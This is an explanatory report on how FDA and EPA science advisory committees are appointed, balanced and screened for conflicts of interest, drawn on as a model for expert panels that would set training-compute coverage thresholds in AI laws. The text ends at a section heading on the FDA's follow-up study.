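# FDA and EPA science advisory committees as models for expert panels on AI thresholds

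## What science advisory committees do and what an AI coverage threshold is

A science advisory committee is a group of people, mostly from outside government, who give a government agency advice that it is free to reject. Two US agencies have consulted such committees for decades: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs, vaccines and medical devices may go on sale, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, pesticides and industrial chemicals. Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence now need outside expertise to decide which AI models and developers a law should cover. Several laws use a numerical threshold, usually the amount of computation used to train a model, and that threshold needs revisiting as the technology changes. Setting up and using a panel to advise on it would involve many of the choices that the FDA and EPA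 have already made about whom to appoint, what to ask them and how to respond.

### Why agencies ask outsiders

*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, a Congressional Research Service report (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024), counts 1,021 federal advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year. Statutes required 58% of them. The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, had 264, while the Department of Housing and Urban Development had three.

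The most obvious reason to have an advisory committee is expertise. No agency can employ a leading specialist in every rare disease or every solvent, but a professor who would never take a government job may well serve a few days a year. An agency also gains some credibility when outsiders review the evidence before it decides, especially if the decision will anger people. The FDA (2026) appealed to this credibility when it advertised for new members in September, describing its committees as independent bodies and a cornerstone of a transparent process.

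The legal requirement for public scrutiny came from distrust of the committees themselves. In 1970 a House committee found that agencies were widely setting up advisory bodies without a common policy. In 1972 a Senate report warned that people could use such bodies, out of public view, to influence government in ways that did not serve the public. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) that year.

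Under Congress' *5 U.S.C. Chapter 10 (FACA)* (2022), only the President or a federal officer may decide what to do about a matter on which a committee has reported, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise. There is a good case for this rule, since committee members serve part-time, are unelected, and do not have to enforce the result. The official who decides has to weigh the law and practical constraints along with the science, and answers to Congress and the courts for the outcome. An agency can therefore go against a unanimous committee, although some statutes require it to give reasons when it does (a "duty to explain").

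### The FDA and EPA committees

Each FDA committee reviews products in a field of medicine or of a particular type, such as cancer drugs or vaccines. Its members include physicians, researchers, biostatisticians, patient advocates and consumer representatives. The company whose product is under review, called the sponsor, supplies most of the evidence the committee sees. When the agency is uncertain about something, it asks the committee for advice through written charge questions, which set the limits of what the members advise on. A typical charge question might be whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular group of patients.

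The EPA has four main scientific bodies, which deal mostly with the science behind rules and risk assessments. The Science Advisory Board (SAB) has the widest remit. According to an EPA call for nominations, Congress directed the agency in 1978 to establish the board to advise the Administrator, who heads the agency, on the science underlying its rules. The seven members of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) advise on the national limits for common air pollutants such as ozone and fine particles. The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) Scientific Advisory Panel reviews the science on how pesticides affect people and the environment. The Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals (SACC) reviews the EPA's risk evaluations of industrial chemicals.

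### What FACA requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) covers a committee if the President or an agency sets it up or uses it to get advice, and if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. It does not cover committees that the National Academy of Sciences creates, which have separate rules. A committee cannot meet until its charter is on file with the agency head and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. The charter gives the committee's objectives and scope, the official it reports to, its duties, its estimated annual cost and how often it expects to meet. A committee ends after two years unless it is renewed or Congress has set a different term.

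A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. An agency that creates a committee on its own authority must file a plan showing how it will find candidates and which kinds of expertise or interest it will draw on. Congress did not list the points of view that count, so people can dispute whether a committee is fairly balanced.

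Congress also called for provisions to keep a committee's advice free of inappropriate influence from special interests or the authority that appoints its members. At the FDA the obvious special interest is the sponsor, and at the EPA it is the industry that a rule would affect. The appointing authority is usually the agency itself. Protection from the agency is weaker than it sounds, because the text is a set of guidelines for people drafting legislation, and agency heads must follow them only so far as they apply. The Act also gives the agency considerable control over meetings. A federal officer calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda unless the committee advises the President, and may adjourn the meeting whenever the officer thinks the public interest requires it. The committee cannot meet without that officer present.

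The rules on openness are firmer. The agency must announce meetings in advance in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the public may attend and submit statements. Anyone may inspect the committee's working papers, drafts and reports unless freedom-of-information law exempts them. The committee keeps detailed minutes, which its chair certifies. An agency head who wants to close part of a meeting must give written reasons. A federal regulation exempts subcommittees that report only to their parent committee from all these requirements, so some of the work can happen in private.

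Most outside scientists on these committees serve as special government employees, who perform temporary duties for the government, paid or unpaid, on no more than 130 days in any 365. They are subject to federal conflict-of-interest law, and the government expects them to give their own best judgment. Other committees also have "representative" members, whose job can be to present the view of a particular group, as Stuessy and Marchsteiner explain.

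### What a coverage threshold does

A coverage threshold is a number in a law that determines which AI models or developers the law applies to. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened, describes thresholds in general as simple decision rules that apply more scrutiny when some quantity exceeds a set value. Thresholds are common in other fields. US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from the record-keeping duties of the Fair Labor Standards Act. The aim is to put heavy obligations on those who can do the most damage and can afford to comply.

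AI coverage thresholds are usually set in terms of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros, and raising the exponent by one means ten times as much computation.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, uses two numerical thresholds, the first of which is for training computation. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for good outputs). Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, and must publish basic facts about each new frontier model by the time they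 release it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

The second number is $500 million in annual revenue. Frontier developers that exceeded it in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates' revenue, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

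The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower than California's. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, an annex to the Act also lets the regulator consider other criteria, including the size of the data set, results on capability tests, and whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. New York uses the same 10^26 threshold as California, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026).

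Compute is a practical measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. There are also accepted methods for measuring it, and a company that runs the data center may be able to check the figure. Tests of what a model can do measure the danger that worries lawmakers more directly, but the results arrive only after training, and the number of users is known only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* weighed these points and advised against using training compute alone.

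### Why the numbers age

Training compute is a proxy for how much harm a model could do, and it becomes less accurate over time. One reason is that as compute gets cheaper, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, including some who are well behind the leaders. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) warned in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, a response to a draft of the California report, that a law can end up covering large models that experience has shown to be manageable while missing dangerous models.

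The misses come mainly from more efficient training. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the fastest, the same drop would happen in under seven months, and few legislatures could keep up with that.

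Developers have also found ways to add capability that a count of training operations largely misses. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, or spend more computation when the model is in use, letting it reason at length or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation to answer. The hundredfold gap is an illustration, not a measurement, but none of the threshold laws the paper compares imposes any duty based on computation during use. In 2025, Weil and colleagues partly answered this problem by observing that, for any fixed amount of computation during use, the model with more training tends to do better. They wanted to keep compute as a first filter and add capability tests.

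By December 2026 there was direct evidence that California's threshold of 10^26 operations was missing some frontier models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. It also reports his claim that reliance on 10^26 had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figures include reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts that stage, so these models do fall below its threshold, and the law only encourages reporting of incidents involving them. A reply to the post points out that because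 McCandlish said "most", Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 training operations for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a threshold at that level would burden smaller developers and give better-funded ones an advantage. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports his reasoning that the leading models take roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times more. A revenue test like California's would address part of the objection because it spares small firms the heavier duties. It is harder to resolve the discrepancy between Sacks's figure for the leading models and McCandlish's figure for most of Anthropic's models, which is at least ten times lower. Both could be right about different models, but outsiders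 can seldom check because the labs generally keep their training compute secret.

Switching to another measure would not remove the problem. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) considers pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, as a basis for limits that labs would adopt themselves. Loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after that stage, but it does not account for the reinforcement learning that follows.

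### Three kinds of question

An FDA committee considers whether a particular product is safe enough, given its benefits to patients. It reviews the trial evidence on that product, and the agency then makes a decision.

CASAC advises the EPA on what limit on the concentration of an air pollutant would protect health. Studies of how illness and death change with exposure bear directly on where to set that limit. The decision still requires judgment, particularly if harm tapers off gradually and the data show no safe level. But the limit is at least meant to track the harm itself, and the EPA considers air that exceeds it unhealthy.

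An AI coverage threshold determines whom a law covers. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations is not a violation, and a model trained with fewer is not necessarily safe. The EPA uses similar thresholds. Under one Clean Air Act program, a plant needs a permit if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, or 100 tons in certain industries. These thresholds identify the plants that warrant a regulator's attention, though emissions below them can still be harmful.

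Scientists can do much to help set a coverage threshold by estimating how closely compute tracks capability, how fast training is becoming more efficient, and how many developers a given threshold would cover. The choice also depends on how heavy the duties are, how many companies the state can supervise, and how bad it would be to miss one. Lawmakers may also decide to cover every company for some purposes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, though the proposal is not law. Mistakes in setting a coverage threshold are harder to notice than mistakes about a drug, because a developer has no duty to report on a model that the law leaves out.

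## How committee members are chosen and removed

The Federal Advisory Committee Act leaves the choice of members largely to the agency. At both the FDA and the EPA, staff ask the public for nominations and screen them, and then the agency head or a delegate appoints the members. Whoever appoints members can usually dismiss them. Since 2021, two administrations have each used that power to dismiss all the members of the EPA's two best-known committees and start again.

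### How the FDA fills a seat

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Each year the FDA publishes a notice in the Federal Register asking for nominations. Anyone may nominate a qualified person, including themselves. The agency looks for names in professional societies, universities, trade associations, patient groups and its own staff.

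The directors of FDA offices and divisions, along with the federal officers who run the committees, screen nominees for competence and suitability, according to *Advisory Committee; Gastrointestinal Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026). Some of the staff who bring questions to a committee can therefore influence who will answer them. The FDA commissioner, or someone the commissioner designates, then selects the members and the chair for terms of up to four years.

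A typical committee has a chair, several expert members, a consumer representative, an industry representative and sometimes a patient representative, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers Regarding Advisory Committee Membership*. The agency's *Request for Nominations for Individuals and Consumer Organizations for Advisory Committees* (2025) invites consumer organizations to help select the consumer representatives. Industry representatives do not vote. For the gastrointestinal committee, the FDA now excludes current employees of companies it regulates, unless a statute requires an industry representative for the matter at hand.

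The FDA can also add voting members for a single meeting. If the standing members lack some expertise or too few of them can attend, it may borrow members from its other committees or bring in outside experts as special government employees. The gastrointestinal committee's new terms also let the FDA do this whenever the commissioner considers it appropriate. That committee needs only two permanent voting members, although the FDA expects it to have ten. An official with this much freedom could choose most of a panel after learning what it will discuss.

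Recent changes to the rules for the Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee, which advises on medicines that pharmacies mix to order, also favor the commissioner. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) described a core of 12 voting members with overlapping terms, and normally no more than ten members borrowed from other committees. The FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee Charter*, dated April 25, 2026, requires at least ten voting members, sets no limit on borrowing and lets the commissioner appoint people for shorter terms. It also drops the reference to overlapping terms, which make it harder for one official to fill every seat at once.

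The charter is ambiguous about whether the commissioner needs a reason to remove a member. Members serve "at the discretion of" the commissioner, which suggests that no reason is needed. But a later passage allows a term to end early for good cause, such as frequent absence, breaking the committee's rules, or a demonstrated bias that prevents objective advice. A dismissed member could argue that the second passage limits the first, but the wording gives members little assurance of keeping their seats.

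On September 30, 2026, the FDA began a national recruitment drive with two notices, one for scientific and technical voting members and the other for consumer representatives. It sought candidates for every committee with a current or expected vacancy, in fields from cancer to medical devices, and directed them all to a single application portal. Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner who announced the drive, had held the post since Marty Makary resigned in May. Diamantas has since resigned, effective December 4, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will succeed him. A different commissioner may therefore appoint people who applied while Diamantas was in office.

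### The peptide panel of July 2026

The compounding committee met on July 23 and 24, 2026, to consider seven peptides, short chains of amino acids that wellness clinics promote for injuries, sleep and aging. None is an approved drug, and FDA scientists advised against letting pharmacies compound them. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whose department includes the FDA, had called himself a "big fan" of peptides and promised to lift restrictions on them.

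HealthDay's *FDA Scientists Warn Against Expanded Peptide Access as Kennedy Reshapes Advisory Panel* (2026) reports that earlier members of the FDA's Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee came mostly from universities, including Duke, Harvard and Johns Hopkins, and repeatedly voted against peptides. The FDA's *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee Roster* of June 29 lists 12 voting members, nine of whom began their terms between April 19 and May 31. Seven of those nine were physicians at private clinics or health companies, the other two were pharmacists, and the roster lists no university post for any of them. The chair and the consumer representative's seat were vacant.

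The new group consisted mainly of people who prescribe, produce or promote peptides (Perrone, 2026, *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*). One of the pharmacists was Bobby Harshbarger, a Tennessee state senator whose mother, a member of Congress, had written to Kennedy the year before urging him to relax restrictions on several peptides. The FDA commissioner or a designee formally has the power to appoint members, but NOTUS's *FDA Advisers With Ties to the Peptide Industry Recommend Unapproved Peptides* attributes the choices to Kennedy. It also reports that six of the eight new members who took part in July run clinics that sell peptides.

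The week before the meeting, RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, a regulatory affairs newsletter, reported that FDA staff had raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest on the panel. Paul Knoepfler, a University of California, Davis, professor who follows the use of unproven peptides, said Kennedy seemed to have "stacked the committee". Peter Lurie, a former FDA official who now leads a consumer advocacy group, said a reputable panel would typically exclude people with a financial interest in the result. A health department spokesperson said the members had gone through the same ethics review as all FDA advisory candidates, and that the department had dropped anyone who could not meet its requirements.

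The department can partly defend its choice of members by citing the charter, which reserves places for pharmacists with current experience in compounding and for physicians who know the practice, so some members are bound to earn money from it. The charter also reserves places for the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy and the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets quality standards for medicines. But it calls for patient and public health advocacy organizations too, and the June roster doesn't identify anyone as representing one. The need for compounding experience also doesn't explain why so many members had businesses tied to the specific products under review.

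The FDA responded to the criticism. *RFK Jr. calls himself a 'big fan,' so does Joe Rogan* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the agency added experts in the week of the meeting, including academics with no connection to the industry. *Short Takes* (APC, 2026), a newsletter from a trade group for compounding pharmacies, reports that eight temporary members were added. The FDA's final roster, *Pharmacy Compounding Advisory Committee (PCAC) Meeting* (2026), lists them with 11 standing members, eight of whom were appointed that spring. Five of the temporary members had university posts, and two others served as the consumer and patient representatives.

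With these additions, the spring appointees made up eight of the 19 voting members (42%), but their share was larger on each peptide. The FDA restricted six of the eight temporary members and two standing members to particular peptides, so only 12 to 15 people could vote on each one. The spring appointees were a majority of the eligible voters on six peptides and exactly half on the seventh, emideltide, the only one the panel voted against. The roster cannot show how other experts would have voted, but the earlier panels give some idea.

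Asare Christian, a new member whose Pennsylvania clinic advertises peptide treatments, defended the result to reporters as a matter of patient access, according to Michigan Public's *FDA panel supports broadening access to peptides popular on the gray market* (2026). Speakers at the meeting argued that patients were already buying unregulated peptides online and would be safer with a pharmacy's product. Doctors who treat such patients know something about that market that a university pharmacologist may not. That is a reason to hear from them, but an agency can invite them to speak without giving them a vote.

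### How the EPA fills a seat

The EPA also starts with a public call for names. In 2025 it allowed 30 days for nominations to its general science board (the SAB) and its clean air committee (CASAC). Staff then evaluate the candidates and usually publish their names for comment before the Administrator decides. The Clean Air Act reserves three of CASAC's seven seats for a member of the National Academy of Sciences, a physician and a representative of state air pollution agencies. The current members have two-year terms, from 2026 to 2028.

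In July 2019, GAO reported that the EPA generally followed its own appointment process for most of its 22 advisory committees, but omitted an important step when it appointed 20 members to the SAB and CASAC in fiscal year 2018. Staff were supposed to document which candidates they considered best qualified and why. The files for those two committees contained no such documents because senior managers had asked for briefings instead. Without a written recommendation, nobody outside the agency can tell whether the Administrator accepted or overruled the staff's judgment.

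GAO also found that the share of university employees on the SAB fell from 77% in January 2017, when the first Trump administration took office, to 50% in March 2018. Ethics officials had not signed and dated an estimated 23% of the financial disclosure forms that GAO examined across the agency's committees, so the EPA had no record that anyone had finished checking those forms for conflicts. This was a failure of routine administration, but the drop in academic members had more to do with a policy that the Administrator adopted in October 2017.

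### The grant directive and the courts

On October 31, 2017, EPA Administrator Scott Pruitt barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on the agency's advisory committees. The directive exempted state, tribal and local government agencies that received grants. Pruitt argued that advisers should be financially independent of the agency, and pointed to the millions of dollars in grants that committee members had received.

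This argument has some merit, since a scientist who hopes for another grant might hesitate to offend the agency. Critics replied that grants pay for research and do not depend on reaching a conclusion the EPA likes. They also objected that the directive was one-sided, because it excluded many of the academics most active in environmental health, a field in which the EPA is an important funder, while people employed by regulated companies remained eligible.

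Two federal courts ruled against the directive in 2020. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, a district judge in New York held in February that the agency had given no adequate reason for abandoning its long-standing practice of appointing grant holders, and she later struck down the ban. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington reached a similar conclusion in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler*. Federal ethics rules already addressed grants, and the EPA had not explained why it abandoned its earlier view that holding a grant did not compromise a member's advice. The EPA decided in June not to appeal the New York ruling.

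Both courts faulted the EPA for failing to justify a change of policy. Neither held that an agency could never exclude its grant holders or that academics were entitled to a certain share of the seats, so a later administrator could try again with better reasons.

### Two dismissals

The Biden administration removed every member of the SAB and CASAC in March 2021, including those whose terms had years to run. Administrator Michael Regan said he needed to "reverse deficiencies" in the previous administration's appointments (Guillén 2026, *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*). The court rulings gave him a specific deficiency to cite, but they did not require him to dismiss everyone. He could have reopened the committees to grant holders and filled seats as terms ended.

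Two of the dismissed advisers, Louis Anthony Cox and Stanley Young, sued. They argued that the dismissals were arbitrary and that the new CASAC was unbalanced because it had no member from industry. In February 2022, a federal judge in Washington refused to halt the committee's work. Both men now sit on CASAC, and Cox chairs it.

On January 28, 2025, eight days into President Trump's second term, the EPA again dismissed all members of both committees. James Payne, the acting administrator, told them that this would ensure the agency received advice "consistent with its legal obligations". In March the EPA gave another reason, that it was reversing the politicization of the committees under President Biden. Earthjustice, an environmental law organization, called the dismissals a purge and said that the agency had offered no justification. The group also rejected any comparison with 2021, when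 the EPA was correcting a policy that courts had found illegal.

Earthjustice often opposes the EPA in court, but its distinction is fair, within limits. Neither of the 2025 statements identifies an unlawful rule or an unqualified member. Still, both administrations ended members' terms without making individual complaints against them, and the second could cite the first as a precedent. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board* (2026) describes a back-and-forth battle in which each administration purges its predecessor's boards. An adviser who has seen this happen twice has reason to think that members will lose their seats when the party that appointed them loses power.

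The second replacement also took much longer. In 2021 the EPA named new members to both committees by early August, about four months after the dismissals. In 2025 it opened nominations on May 1 and renewed the charters in August and September, but CASAC had no members until March 9, 2026, and the SAB had none until April 17. For more than 13 months, the EPA had no statutory committee to consult about its air quality limits.

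### The EPA's 2026 appointments

The new CASAC contains no university researchers. Two of its seven members work for state environmental agencies, in Texas and Indiana, and two work for companies, the steelmaker Nucor and Orion Engineered Carbons. Cox and Young come from consulting firms, and the seventh member is a physician at an eye practice. In the EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026), Administrator Lee Zeldin stressed that the state appointments would give a stronger voice to the states, which share the work of regulating air pollution. He also promised rigorous and independent advice.

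Reilly and Guillén (2026) report in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that academics usually make up most of CASAC, and that the EPA had received many academic nominations this time. A shortage of candidates therefore does not explain their absence. Reilly and Guillén also note that Cox led a bitterly contested review of the soot standards during Trump's first term, and that another new member belongs to a group that disputes mainstream climate science. The committee is likely to work on the limits for lead, ozone and nitrogen oxides, and academic scientists have done much of the health research on these pollutants.

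The SAB's membership is quite different. Bloomberg Law counts 21 academics and five industry employees among its 37 members. Academics hold 57% of the seats, a larger share than in March 2018. Going by the list in the EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Science Advisory Board* (2026), three of the other 11 members come from state agencies, two from water utilities, including the chair, and most of the remaining six from consulting firms. The industry members come from Dow, ExxonMobil, the agricultural company Corteva and the chemical maker Chemours, which has two.

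Numbers like these show where members work, which is only a rough guide to their views. Guillén reports that the board includes a prominent critic of mainstream climate science, and that the academics' fields include economics, radiation, farming and water treatment. A mostly academic board could still have nobody who works on the pollutant in question. Consultants are especially hard to classify because their clients may include companies, governments or both.

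On July 1, 2026, the EPA appointed new members to its chemicals committee, the SACC. The next day, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, objected in *Trump EPA stacks science panel with chemical industry insiders* (2026) that many of the members had been paid to play down chemical risks or worked for companies that would gain from weaker rules. EDF singled out Michael Dourson, who withdrew as a nominee to run the EPA's chemicals office during Trump's first term after opposition from both parties. EDF didn't break down the members by employer, so its charge of stacking is harder to assess than the complaint about CASAC.

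### What courts require under fair balance

People who think a committee is stacked can sue under the Act's fair-balance requirement, but they seldom win. The Act does not specify which views a committee must include, so an agency can often describe the committee's function to fit the members it has chosen.

President Reagan asked a group made up mostly of business executives to look for savings in the federal government, and people who relied on federal food programs complained that nobody on it spoke for them. In 1983, in *National Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee*, the appeals court in Washington let them bring the case but ruled against them. The court reasoned that the group's job was to apply private-sector management methods to government, and that executives were suited to it.

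Judges have also disagreed about whether they can decide such cases at all. In 1989 consumer groups challenged a committee on food safety that had several members with industry ties and no consumer advocate. The appeals court rejected the challenge by two votes to one in *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the committee was balanced, and the other thought the law gave courts no standard to apply. The third judge would have found a violation.

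Appeals courts elsewhere have also split. In 2008 the court for the western states declined to rule on whether a trade committee needed a public health representative, because it found no meaningful standard in the law for deciding. In 2020 the court for New England held in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Wheeler*, a challenge to Pruitt's grant directive, that judges could review claims about balance and inappropriate influence. Whether a court will review a challenge can therefore depend on where it is filed.

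The FDA's account of balance leaves much room for discretion. The agency says it reviews the gastrointestinal committee's membership as a whole for the necessary knowledge, insight and scientific perspective, and seeks nominations from all regions and many kinds of organization. These criteria mainly concern expertise, so a committee could meet them even if every member took the same side on the question before it. The EPA could likewise defend the new CASAC by pointing to its mix of states, companies, consultants and a physician, since the Act does not mention academics.

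Challengers are more likely to succeed when a committee is plainly one-sided or the agency has ignored the Act's procedures. In October 2020, a federal judge in Washington found that a presidential commission on policing was unlawfully unbalanced because all its members came from law enforcement. He ordered the commission to stop work until it complied, but later allowed its report to be published with a notice about the violation.

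Two more recent cases, both in Massachusetts, went against the second Trump administration. In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines, and appointed replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found in a preliminary ruling that the new membership probably violated the Act, noting how few of the members had meaningful experience with vaccines. He suspended 13 of the appointments and the votes the new committee had taken. The remedy was unusually strong, and the ruling shows that a court can enforce the fair balance requirement when it compares members' experience with the committee's work.

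In the other case, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers, all known for doubting mainstream views of climate change, to write a report on the subject. The Energy Department argued that the Act did not apply to its Climate Working Group. Judge William Young disagreed, and ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law in setting up and running the group. By then the researchers had published their report, the department had disbanded them, and the EPA had cited their work in proposing to revoke its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health.

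## Whether members' financial ties change their votes

Many of the specialists who advise the FDA on a drug have financial ties to its maker or a rival company, such as consulting work, clinical trial work or shares. Federal rules determine which of these people may vote, and since 2006 several researchers have compared their votes with those of members without ties. Ties are common but seldom decide the result of a meeting. It is harder to establish whether they sway individual members, and the answer seems to depend on the kind of tie.

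### The FDA's conflict rules

Federal criminal law bars special government employees from taking part in a matter that could affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, child or business partner, unless the FDA grants a waiver. Before each meeting, members fill in a confidential form listing any investments, consulting work, grants and contracts related to the topic. FDA staff look for financial conflicts and for "appearance issues", such as a close relationship with someone at the company, that might lead a reasonable person to doubt a member's impartiality. Industry representatives are exempt. According to GAO, the staff rely on what members disclose and do not check other sources, which FDA officials consider unreliable or not directly relevant.

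A member with a financial conflict either sits out the meeting or gets a waiver. The FDA can grant a waiver if the committee's need for the member outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is probably too small to affect the member's work. The agency must normally publish the size and nature of the interest, and its reasons for granting the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms received a waiver to help review an injection for leg pain. The FDA considered the member's expertise necessary and noted that the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate. Members whose ties could make them appear biased need a separate authorization, which the FDA does not publish.

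According to GAO, the FDA invited members 2,566 times to 107 drug committee meetings between June 2018 and September 2024, excluding meetings on opioids. About 5% of the invitations (123) led to a recusal, decided by either the member or the agency, and 2% (51) led to a waiver. Of the waivers, 24 were for the cancer drugs committee.

Congress tightened the rules in 2007. The statute allowed a waiver only if the committee needed the member's "essential expertise", and it limited how many waivers the FDA could grant. The limit became stricter each year until fiscal 2012. In 2008 the FDA went further than the law required and capped the combined disqualifying interests of a member, spouse and minor children at $50,000.

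In 2012 Congress repealed the limit on waivers and the special FDA prohibition, leaving the general federal law in force. The amended text, in US Code's *Conflicts of interest* (2018), requires the FDA to recruit more actively, to ask for referrals at least every 180 days, and to issue guidance on how it reviews interests that members disclose but that do not disqualify them. The FDA withdrew its 2008 guidance in 2019, intending to update it, but had published no replacement by March 2026, so outsiders cannot check whether the agency treats similar cases alike.

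### The cost in expertise

The main argument for relaxing the rules was that they excluded the most knowledgeable people. Doctors who have run trials of a new type of drug have often done so with company funding, and a small specialty may have few other candidates. In the early 1990s, an Institute of Medicine committee was already concerned that the FDA's handling of conflicts might be depriving it of essential expertise while doing little to protect its integrity. According to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Conflict Of Interest Waivers Get Support From Study*, a later analysis commissioned by the FDA found that committees free of conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps unfeasible in some fields.

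Vacancies on the committees reached 24% in fiscal 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. The limit on waivers was strictest that year, but slow appointments can also leave seats empty, so the figure does not show how many experts the rules excluded.

Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), however, found in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* that seven of 16 drug committees kept the share of participants with a conflict at or below 20%. They concluded that, with enough effort, the FDA could assemble committees largely or completely free of conflicts. But the share ranged from 10% on the reproductive drugs committee to 51% on the anesthetics committee, so what is feasible in one specialty may not be in another.

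### Votes from 2001 to 2004

Peter Lurie, who criticized the peptide panel in 2026, worked in 2006 for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. He and his colleagues reviewed the agendas and transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. Their data came from the statements of members' conflicts that an official read aloud at the start of nearly every meeting. At least one member or temporary voting member had a conflict at 73% of meetings. When each person's attendance at each meeting is counted separately, 28% of attendances involved a conflict, and only about 1% of members were recused.

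Thirty percent of the investments that members disclosed exceeded $25,000, and 19% of the consulting arrangements paid more than $10,000. At the time, the FDA automatically excluded people only if they had more than $100,000 invested in an affected company or if such investments exceeded 15% of their net worth.

Lurie and colleagues took one yes-or-no question about a specific drug from each meeting that had one, 76 in all. They found no relationship between how many panel members had conflicts of interest and how favorable the panel was to the drug. They then compared individual members with their colleagues at the same meeting, which is a better test because they all heard the same evidence about the same drug. But this comparison requires a split vote and at least one member with a financial tie, so few meetings qualified, and only 11 of those had a member with a tie to the sponsor.

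Oddly, members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely than colleagues without ties to vote for the drug under review. Members with ties to the drug's own sponsor were, if anything, less likely to vote for it, although with so few meetings the second difference could easily be chance. A simulation gave similar results. It drew conflicted members' votes at random, using the proportion of yes votes among their unconflicted colleagues at each meeting. It predicted 29.5 yes votes from members with competitor ties, with a 95% range of 23.5 to 34.5, but they cast 36.

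One explanation is that members with a tie to any drug company tend to view the whole industry favorably. Another is that the FDA had already screened out the members with the strongest links to sponsors.

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes without everyone who had a conflict, and no meeting's result changed. The margin became less favorable to the drug at 31 of the 43 meetings with a conflict and more favorable at eight. This does not by itself show a bias toward approval, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favor, and removing anyone from a unanimous panel shrinks the margin.

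The study's dates exclude a famous 2005 meeting, at which a panel considered whether three painkillers known as COX-2 inhibitors were safe enough to stay on the market. Members who had consulted for the makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the panel would have recommended withdrawing two of the three drugs.

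### The FDA's follow-up study

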